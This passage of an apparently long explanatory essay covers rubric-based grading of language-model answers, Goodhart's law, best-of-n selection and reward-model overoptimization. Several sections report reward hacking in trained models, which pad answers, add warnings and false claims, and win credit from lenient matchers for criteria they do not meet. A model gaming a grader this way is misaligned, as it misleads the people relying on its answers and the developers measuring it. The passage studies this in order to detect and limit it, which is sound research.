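Fabbri and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis by Maxime Peyrard, which found that metrics agreed with each other on summaries of the quality common in older evaluations but differed greatly on the better summaries of newer systems. A metric tested on weak systems may therefore be a poor guide to strong ones.

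The human ratings were also inconsistent. The experts' agreement was only 0.41 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.71 after they looked again at the summaries they disagreed on and could see each other's scores. The average ratings of experts and crowd workers had a correlation close to zero. "Agreement with human judgement" can therefore mean quite different things depending on whom the researchers asked.

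### Marks for students' summaries

Agreement can be closer when a model learns directly from human marks. Morris, Crossley and colleagues (2024), in *Formative Feedback on Student-Authored Summaries in Intelligent Textbooks Using Large Language Models*, trained models to predict human scores for the content and wording of summaries. The models explained 82 per cent of the variance in content scores and 70 per cent in wording scores, equivalent to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.84. Summary Street's scores mostly matched teachers' scores less closely, though the summaries and marking schemes were different.

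Content was easier to predict than wording, which fits the other studies. Higgins and Heilman's warning applies here too, since a strong correlation on ordinary summaries doesn't show how the models would score a copied or padded one.

### Experts' overall preferences

A stronger test is to ask experts which of two answers is better and check whether that answer gets the higher coverage score. *ExecRubrics* (2026), a paper on automating rubric checks, defines *preference accuracy* as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher rubric score. Random guessing gives 50 per cent if there are no ties. This definition counts ties as failures, which matters for rubrics with few criteria because two answers often get the same score.

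In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn survey articles in 75 research fields into questions and rubrics. Their 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, rated how fully an answer covered each rubric item, from 0 to 4. They also compared pairs of answers and chose the better one.

The best models' coverage ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the experts'. The average ratings of GPT-4.1 mini and the experts differed by only 0.11 points, but this again hid errors on single items, as the model rated 26 per cent of items completely covered and the experts only 12 per cent.

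GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the experts' preferences 71 per cent of the time when it simply chose between the two answers, and 74 per cent when its coverage ratings were added to that choice. The experts agreed with each other 84 per cent of the time, so the rubric closed about a quarter of the gap between the model and the experts. This small gain is evidence that coverage carries some information about what experts value. However, the study tested the rubric only in combination with the model's own preference, so it doesn't show how well coverage alone would predict the experts' choices.

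A study with 51 lawyers gave less encouraging results. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of legal work, each at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompts asked for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. On each task, a lawyer either scored the three versions with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The rubrics gave points for required content, structure and style, and deducted points for invented or irrelevant material.

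| Result | Rubric | Choosing between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that put the higher level ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Rubric scores were barely better than chance at identifying which of two versions was meant to be better. On any single criterion, the two versions earned the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The rank correlation exaggerates the difference between the methods, because each task has only three levels and swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the first row gives a fairer comparison. Eight language models also ranked the higher level first more often when they compared pairs than when they used the rubric.

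Much of the lawyers' success may have come from length, as the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker version in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, then asked lawyers to choose again. They estimate that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it. If this held for every comparison, the lawyers' 16.9-point advantage would shrink to about 6 points, compared with the rubric's 4 points. Length may also partly explain the rubric scores. Some of the association may not be bias, since longer legal work may be better because it deals with more exceptions.

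*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the study's prompts changed all six qualities together, whereas real answers often differ in which legal issues they discuss, and rubrics are good at detecting that. It also notes that nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers. The study is therefore evidence against these particular rubrics on this kind of difference, but it doesn't show that preferences are always better. The review cites a study of US examinations in which a model that compared pairs of answers, given the rubric, did about as well as one that scored each answer separately.

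Experts have biases of their own, so a grader that disagrees with them about content may sometimes be right. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys, found that automatic scores matched experts less well on content than on outlines or references. It suggests that section titles and headings partly influenced how the experts judged content.

Preferences and rubric scores can also diverge over time, since judges with a rubric may disagree with judges without one about a model trained on rubric scores.

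### Construct validity

A test's *construct* is the quality it is meant to measure, and its *construct validity* is how well the score reflects that quality. For the water-shortage question, the construct might be how well an answer explains the restrictions and advises the town, and the score might be how many of ten listed facts it includes.

*Construct underrepresentation*, one of two standard threats to construct validity, means the score leaves out part of the target. Recall ignores whether the advice follows from the evidence, so Answer C gets full marks without giving any advice. In RAGTIME, the near-zero tau with citation support shows the same gap.

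*Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in a score caused by something other than what the score is meant to measure, such as filler that a loose matcher accepts. What counts as irrelevant depends on the purpose of the answer. In *ResearchQA*, removing a 250-word limit increased one system's average answer from 267 to 1,431 words and its coverage from 76.2 to 85.3 per cent. Expert-written answers on similar topics averaged 289 words. A researcher compiling a bibliography might value the extra material in the longer answers, but someone who wants a quick answer would not.

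What the human judges did determines whether a study can detect these problems. The last column of the table asks whether an answer could gain credit from the judges for a listed fact that its reader had no use for:

| Study | What the judges did | Credit for a useless listed fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Pradeep and colleagues | Marked facts on a list they had written or edited | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Marked whether a report gave the short answers in a rubric | Yes |
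| Fabbri and colleagues | Rated four qualities from 1 to 5 | No, the relevance rating should fall |
| Yifei and colleagues, coverage | Rated how fully an answer covered each rubric item | Yes |
| Yifei and colleagues, preference | Chose the better of two answers | Only if the judge valued it |
| Yang and colleagues, rubric | Gave and deducted points for listed criteria | Yes, unless a criterion penalized it |
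| Yang and colleagues, preference | Chose the better of two pieces of legal work | Only if the judge valued it |

If human judges miss the same flaws as the grader, even a tau of 1 between their scores would not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that judges who agree with each other may also be relying on the same superficial cue.

High agreement with examiners can also hide reasonable disagreement among them. *SoK* describes a study of a Thai bar examination in which three examiners interpreted an answer differently on a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's, and none matched the minority's, although *SoK* considers the minority's interpretation defensible. These models would probably reject an answer that only the minority would accept.

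## Why a good proxy gets worse when it is used as a target

A coverage score that agrees with human judgement on ordinary answers may stop agreeing with it once people or training methods optimize for the score. An economist and a psychologist described this problem in the 1970s.

### Goodhart and Campbell

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate a formula that used incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people and firms would hold. He tells the story in *Whither Now?*, an account of his career. The formula seemed stable for both narrow money and broad money, which includes deposits that pay interest. The Bank used this apparent stability as one argument for ending its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since it expected to control the amount of money through interest rates instead.

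Banks then competed for deposits by paying more attractive interest, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money, the Bank's main measure, grew far faster than the formula predicted. The formula for narrow money kept working. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the formula that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. Critics of the Bank instead blamed the British failure on overly loose monetary policy.

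Goodhart made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper, lists it as the first to mention Goodhart's law. His claim concerned only governments that rely on a statistical regularity to control something. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. A University of Cambridge page credits Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, with restating the law more briefly and generally.

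In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors more when pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell also cited studies of Soviet industry, where a nail factory would make the largest nails if its target was set by weight and the smallest if it was set by number.

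Goodhart's law describes how a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity being measured. With a coverage grader, the count can become a worse guide to quality, and the answers may also get worse because their writers are trying to raise the count. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value when the scores became the goal.

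### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when someone optimises the proxy. They describe four variants, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus a random error, so choosing the highest score favours large positive errors as well as large values of the goal. If the goal and the error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average on the goal. With a coverage grader, the error might be a matcher's mistake in the writer's favour or a lucky guess about what the list-writer thought important. The highest-scoring answer is probably good, but its score probably overstates how good. Manheim and Garrabrant argue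 that any inexact measure has this effect.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure to values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for, so its readings no longer track wind damage as they usually do. Among ordinary answers to the town's question, those with more listed facts probably explain more. But an answer with all ten facts may just be the newspaper article, like Answer B.

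*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone directly changes a measure that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Students who understand a subject tend to mention more facts and reason better. If a teacher gives students a list of facts to mention, they mention more facts without understanding the subject any better. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher alters the test scores, which then no longer measure learning.

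*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. The students who tried to fool Summary Street wanted a high score, while their teachers wanted good summaries. Sometimes the incentive creates the conflict. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. Reinforcement learning on a coverage score creates a similar incentive, even if the model has no intentions.

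The same pasted answer can be an example of several variants, depending on how it came about. It is extremal if a program generates many answers and picks the one with the most facts, which happens to be a copy. It is causal if a teacher tells a class to copy topic sentences because they score well. It is adversarial if a student pastes the article to get a better grade.

### Effort moves to what is measured

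People who have no wish to cheat may still neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure some of them better than others. The worker divides effort among the tasks, and pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result:

pay = fixed sum + rate 1 × result 1 + rate 2 × result 2 + …

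In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so giving more attention to one task makes attention to the others more burdensome. Raising the pay rate for one task then draws effort away from the rest. They conclude that there is less reason to pay by results on one task when the competing tasks are harder to measure. The best contract may then be a fixed wage, even if some results are easy to measure and workers respond strongly to pay.

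Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to concentrate on the basic skills tested. The theory may also explain why a publication pays a freelance writer by the word but pays its own reporters a fixed wage.

A coverage grader gives credit for each listed fact in an answer. Suppose a student has an hour to answer the town's question. Spending ten minutes finding the price of the pipeline earns credit for a listed fact, but using that time to consider whether the town can wait for the repairs earns nothing. A word limit creates the same tradeoff for a language model, because the words it uses on listed facts leave less room for reasoning.

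The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If looking up the prices also helped the student see which measure made sense, a reward for facts could also improve the reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case leaves out this possibility. They also found that an employer does better to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and to tie only the first worker's pay strongly to results. A grader that scores one writer's whole answer can't divide the work this way.

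### Picking the best of n answers

A small calculation shows how a proxy can work well on ordinary answers and still fail under strong selection. Suppose a program generates n answers to a question and keeps the one that a coverage grader scores highest, a method called *best-of-n sampling*.

Suppose quality and score both follow a bell curve among ordinary answers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. An answer's expected quality is then 0.7 times its score. If we choose the highest-scoring of n answers, its average score is 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100, so its expected quality is 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 and 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76, respectively. The gap between score and quality, called regressional Goodhart, grows with n, but expected quality keeps rising.

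Now suppose that 1 per cent of the answers are copies of the source, each with a score of 5 and a quality of −1. A copy beats practically every ordinary answer, so treat it as always winning when there is one. The chance that none of the n answers is a copy is 0.99ⁿ, and so:

expected quality = 0.99ⁿ × (expected quality without copies) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × (−1)

For n = 10, this is 0.904 × 1.08 − 0.096 = 0.88. For n = 100, it is 0.366 × 1.76 − 0.634 = 0.01, which is about the quality of an ordinary answer picked at random.

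| n | Quality without copies | Chance that a copy wins | Quality with copies | Winner's score with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1% | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 10% | 0.88 | 1.87 |
| 15 | 1.22 | 14% | 0.91 | 2.19 |
| 50 | 1.57 | 39% | 0.56 | 3.34 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 63% | 0.01 | 4.09 |

The winner's quality peaks at about n = 15 and then falls, while its score keeps rising. Score and quality still have a correlation of 0.7 among the ordinary answers. Across all answers, including copies, the correlation is 0.58, which would still look respectable in a validation study. A study that checked only 50 answers would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no copies.

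A score of 5 is realistic if, for example, ordinary answers have an average recall of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, because a copy with perfect recall is then five standard deviations above average. If the standard deviation were 0.2, a copy would score only 2.5 and would lose to the best of 99 ordinary answers almost half the time. If copies are rarer, expected quality starts to fall at a larger n, but it still falls. With one copy in 1,000 answers, it is 1.49 for n = 100 and 0.20 for n = 1,000. The calculation also assumes the answers are independent and the share of copies is fixed. Reinforcement learning would be worse in this respect, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

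El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved a general result about this contrast in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart, and the law is more likely to hold when extreme gaps are common. In the example, the ordinary answers have only moderate gaps between score and quality, but each copy adds a gap of six standard deviations.

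### Over-optimised reward models

The classic experiment on this rise and fall comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and used language models from that year. It studied *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. Unlike coverage graders, reward models have no list of facts, but developers train other models on their scores in the same way.

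Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

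The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves using d, a distance between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. This distance is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

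The number α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain disappears. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score would be 0.83 for n = 10, 1.00 for n = 100, 0.95 for n = 1,000 and 0.66 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

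They link α and β to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, though more slowly. They therefore read the shortfall in α as regressional Goodhart and attribute most of the later fall, which β describes, to extremal Goodhart. In their example of the extremal kind, a proxy model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. They do not expect adversarial Goodhart because they judge their models too weak for it, and they warn that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

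Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores and a smaller fall in those scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters improved its answers overall but barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model only had an effect like that of stopping training early. The experiment could not measure how far the gold model differed from what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

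A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), supports the general picture. It varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain, but in both cases the highest score rises slowly with more data.

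*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared 16 combinations of model size, judge size and response mode. Larger models and larger judges were both associated with higher peak ratings from a gold judge. The paper warns against treating this as a universal law because it tested few combinations, did not repeat runs, and used the same evaluator to rate the models and to help choose which versions to compare.

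### Errors among the best answers

According to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026), a grader's mistakes about the best answers matter much more in training than its mistakes about poor ones.

Their argument starts from the standard training objective, which raises the score and penalises distance from the original model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β). Here β is the strength of the penalty, not Gao and colleagues' β. A small β means strong pressure towards high scores. Zhang and colleagues put quality on a scale from 0 to 1 on which the original model's answers are evenly spread, and assume that the proxy rearranges these values without changing their spread. The distance from the original model then depends only on β, whatever mistakes the proxy makes, while the average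 quality after training is:

average quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

In this formula, q(u) is the true quality of the answer that the proxy scores at u. The exponential makes high values of u count far more than low ones. With β = 0.1, a perfect proxy raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. A proxy that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers also reaches 0.90, but one that reverses the order of the better half reaches only 0.60.

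The formula can also be applied to the best-of-n example, where the top 1 per cent of scores belonged to copies. About 10 per cent of the trained model's answers come from that top 1 per cent when β = 0.1, and 63 per cent when β = 0.01. Selecting the best of 10 and the best of 100 gave the same shares, so training at those strengths would do about as much damage as the selection did.

Rubrics may become less reliable as the model being trained improves. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the question alone, then checked how often the rubrics favoured the answer that GPT-4.1 preferred as a judge. They did so for 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weaker model and 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. The lower figure doesn't mean that the rubrics usually chose the wrong answer, because ties counted as errors and two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria. In long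 training runs on these rubrics, quality peaked early and then dropped quickly. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, the results are weak evidence of how well the rubrics would agree with people.

The theorem is also simpler than real grading because it assumes that the score depends only on quality. Under that assumption, a proxy can misplace an answer but cannot give a good answer and a bad one the same score. Coverage graders regularly produce such ties, as when Answer A keeps its recall after gaining a false claim about poison. Wang and colleagues regard these ties as a basic cause of reward hacking. They argue that reducing many human aims to one number makes different behaviours look the same, and that training then favours whichever is easiest to produce.

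### When a flawed proxy still helps

Optimising a proxy can still improve quality. Wang and colleagues find that a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, and Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose before they fell. Even with the copies in the best-of-n example, picking the best of 15 answers is much better than taking one at random. Regressional Goodhart on its own only makes the gain smaller than you would expect from the score. Someone who uses a coverage score to choose among a few drafts may get a better answer, although the grader would be a poor target for a long training run.

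Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also allows for moderate incentives. How strong incentives should be depends on how hard the other tasks are to measure, and a fixed wage is the extreme case.

In practice, it is hard to know when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold model, and the best-of-n table includes quality because the example defines it. A developer with only the coverage score would see it rise from 1.87 at n = 10 to 4.09 at n = 100 and have no reason to stop at 15. To find the peak, the developer would need a separate judgement of quality on answers produced under the same optimization pressure.

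## Training a model against a coverage score

Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check a final answer or run a test. Open-ended questions have no such check, so many developers now use the rubric score as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early example, had strong language models write rubrics with the help of reference answers, then trained smaller models on the scores. It reported gains in medicine and science, including on GPQA Diamond, a test that doesn't use rubrics.

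### How the score becomes a reward

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The matcher checks each answer against the rubric, and the rubric formula turns its verdicts into a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
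4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the town's question, and a strict matcher grades them with the small rubric from the earlier section:

| Answer | Rubric score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer D (padded, with three false statements) | 1.00 | +0.29 | +1.26 |
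| Answer A | 0.86 | +0.14 | +0.63 |
| Answer A with the poisoning claim | 0.57 | −0.14 | −0.63 |
| Answer C (ten pasted sentences) | 0.43 | −0.29 | −1.26 |

Training pushes the model most strongly towards Answer D, whose false statements the rubric ignores. The model becomes slightly more likely to add half-remembered details to any answer, rather than memorizing Answer D.

A loose matcher that gives Answer C full marks raises the average score to 0.86. Training then pushes the model equally towards the padded answer and the pasted one, but neither towards nor away from Answer A, because its score equals the average.

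### Two matchers and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiments to separate the two problems in this example. A matcher may credit something that an answer doesn't contain, as the loose matcher does with Answer C, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important, as with Answer D.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak matcher, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

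A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results. The panel never supplied a reward, so training could not adapt to its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the two matchers by comparing several candidates with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model. The table gives percentages of all decisions:

| Candidate matcher | Agreed with panel, medicine | Accepted what the panel rejected, medicine | Agreed with panel, science | Accepted what the panel rejected, science |
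|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

The weaker matchers mostly erred by accepting criteria that answers did not meet. In training, this is worse than wrongly rejecting a criterion, which only slows learning, because it rewards an answer for content it lacks.

The panel can also be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini was four to six points behind GPT-OSS-120B. That small gap on ordinary answers poorly predicted how the two matchers would behave in training.

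### The exploitation rate

A rising score during training can reflect better answers, more matcher errors or both. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They looked only at *newly credited* criteria, meaning those the matcher accepted at one check but had rejected at the check before.

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

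Suppose the rubric for the town's question has five criteria, and the model's answers at steps 100 and 125 get these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Matcher, step 100 | Matcher, step 125 | Panel models accepting, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the low reservoir as a reason | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Explains how the leaks made the shortage worse | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Gives the cost of the measure it recommends | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
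| Mentions the closed well | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Says how long the restrictions should last | 1 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Only the criterion about the leaks is rejected by all three panel models, so the exploitation rate is 4/9 = 0.44. Two of the three models also reject the criterion about the closed well, so the rate would be 6/9 = 0.67 if a majority were enough. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

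With the weak matcher, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong matcher, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. By the end of the medical run with the weak matcher, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no model on the panel had marked as met.

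In the weak medical run, the model improved at first, and the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250. The panel's score then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the matcher's score kept rising. This resembles the gap between proxy and gold scores that Gao and colleagues saw with reward models.

Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak matcher rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong matcher reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

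Using a larger model did not solve the problem. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak matcher, earned higher panel scores than the smaller model. But their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly compares the training judge with a stronger one from another model family. Its "overclaim fraction" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. This measures how inflated the score is at a given moment, while the exploitation rate measures how much of the latest progress is inflated.

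### What the matchers got wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found the 53,447 wrongly credited cases mentioned earlier. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence describing why the matcher had failed, without mentioning the topic, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0 per cent).** The criterion is "says that the ban covers garden watering and car washing". The answer mentions only garden watering, and the matcher accepts it.
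- **Unstated content (34.6 per cent).** The matcher infers something that the answer doesn't say. The criterion is "recommends keeping the restrictions until the repairs are done". The answer says that the town should repair its mains and that water is still scarce. The matcher takes this to mean that the restrictions should stay.
- **Loose topical matching (29.4 per cent).** The answer is about the right subject but doesn't make the required point. The criterion is "says that winter rainfall was 40 per cent below average". The answer says that unusual weather affected the water supply, which could also describe a heatwave.

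Matchers gave this kind of partial credit even though the grading prompt told every matcher to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing.

The mix of errors barely changed during training and was almost the same for both matchers, although the weak one made about seven times as many. The model therefore seems to have produced more and more answers of a kind that the matcher had misjudged from the start, rather than discovering a new trick.

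*MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a closely related problem in rubric training, which it calls "vacuous credit". Judges gave high scores for a criterion even when the answer lacked the information or action the criterion required.

### The self-internalization gap

Measuring the exploitation rate is expensive because three frontier models must judge every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how much a model's writing changes when it can see the rubric.

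A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. The logarithm of that probability is zero for a certainty and more negative for an unlikely token. To calculate the gap, the researchers:

1. put a question's criteria in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers
2. calculated the average log-probability per token of these answers, with the criteria still in the instructions
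3. calculated it again for the same answers with only the question in view
4. subtracted the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and averaged over 300 questions

Suppose the average log-probability is −0.90 with the criteria and −1.20 without them. The gap is −1.20 − (−0.90) = −0.30. If training raises the figure without the criteria to −1.05 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.15. The model has become more likely to write, without seeing the criteria, the kind of answer it would write if it saw them.

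This comparison makes sense only if answers written with the rubric in view stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two weak-matcher runs. With the rubric in view, even the untrained model had a panel score of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. These scores hardly changed during training, and they were far above any that training achieved without the rubric in view.

The gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four runs. With the weak matchers, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked. The matcher's score peaked at or near the end, so it did not indicate that the panel's score had peaked. In the three medical runs with different model sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 per cent in panel score, while stopping where the matcher's score was highest lost between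 0.45 and 1.81 per cent. The gap gave a better stopping point, though the improvement was modest.

The gap can only show whether the model is still learning to meet the rubric. In the strong-matcher runs, the gap kept closing until the end, although the answers were getting worse in ways that the rubric didn't measure.

### When the rubric is incomplete

To find these losses, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original and fully trained models' answers to 500 medical questions from the strong-matcher run. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

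For the comparison without a rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives the average ratings:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
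| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In all four runs, all three judges rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower overall. The overall rating fell less with the strong matcher than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points with the weak matcher and 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The judges' instructions probably contributed to the result. Judges were supposed to pay special attention to factual correctness and rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The rating for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, from 7 for none to 1 for five or more. An answer with three times as many claims would therefore get a lower rating even if each claim was just as reliable. A patient reading the longer answer would still see more false statements.

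The trained model's answers did grow, from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. To see why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for these questions. Presence criteria held 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent, with the rest unclassified. The table shows the share of criteria, by weight, that each model's answers met:

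| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids particular content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

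The largest gain was in safety warnings, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but cannot foresee all the ways it might mislead, ramble or exaggerate. The rubric then rewards added material and rarely penalizes mistakes in it.

They also tracked answers to the same questions during training. As an answer met more presence criteria, it tended to become longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of its claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many presence criteria it met (−0.01). This suggests the extra errors came from making more claims, not from claims becoming less reliable.

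The trained model's overall rating without a rubric also fell on HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41, a much smaller drop than on the first set of questions. The absence criteria in HealthBench's rubrics, which carry 22.5 per cent of the weight, can't explain the smaller drop, because the model didn't train on those rubrics.

These results have three main limits. Language models made all the quality judgements, and they might share a bias that the check against human experts didn't reveal. The evidence about presence criteria is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether its answers stayed concise. They trained only once in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

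### Testing the cause

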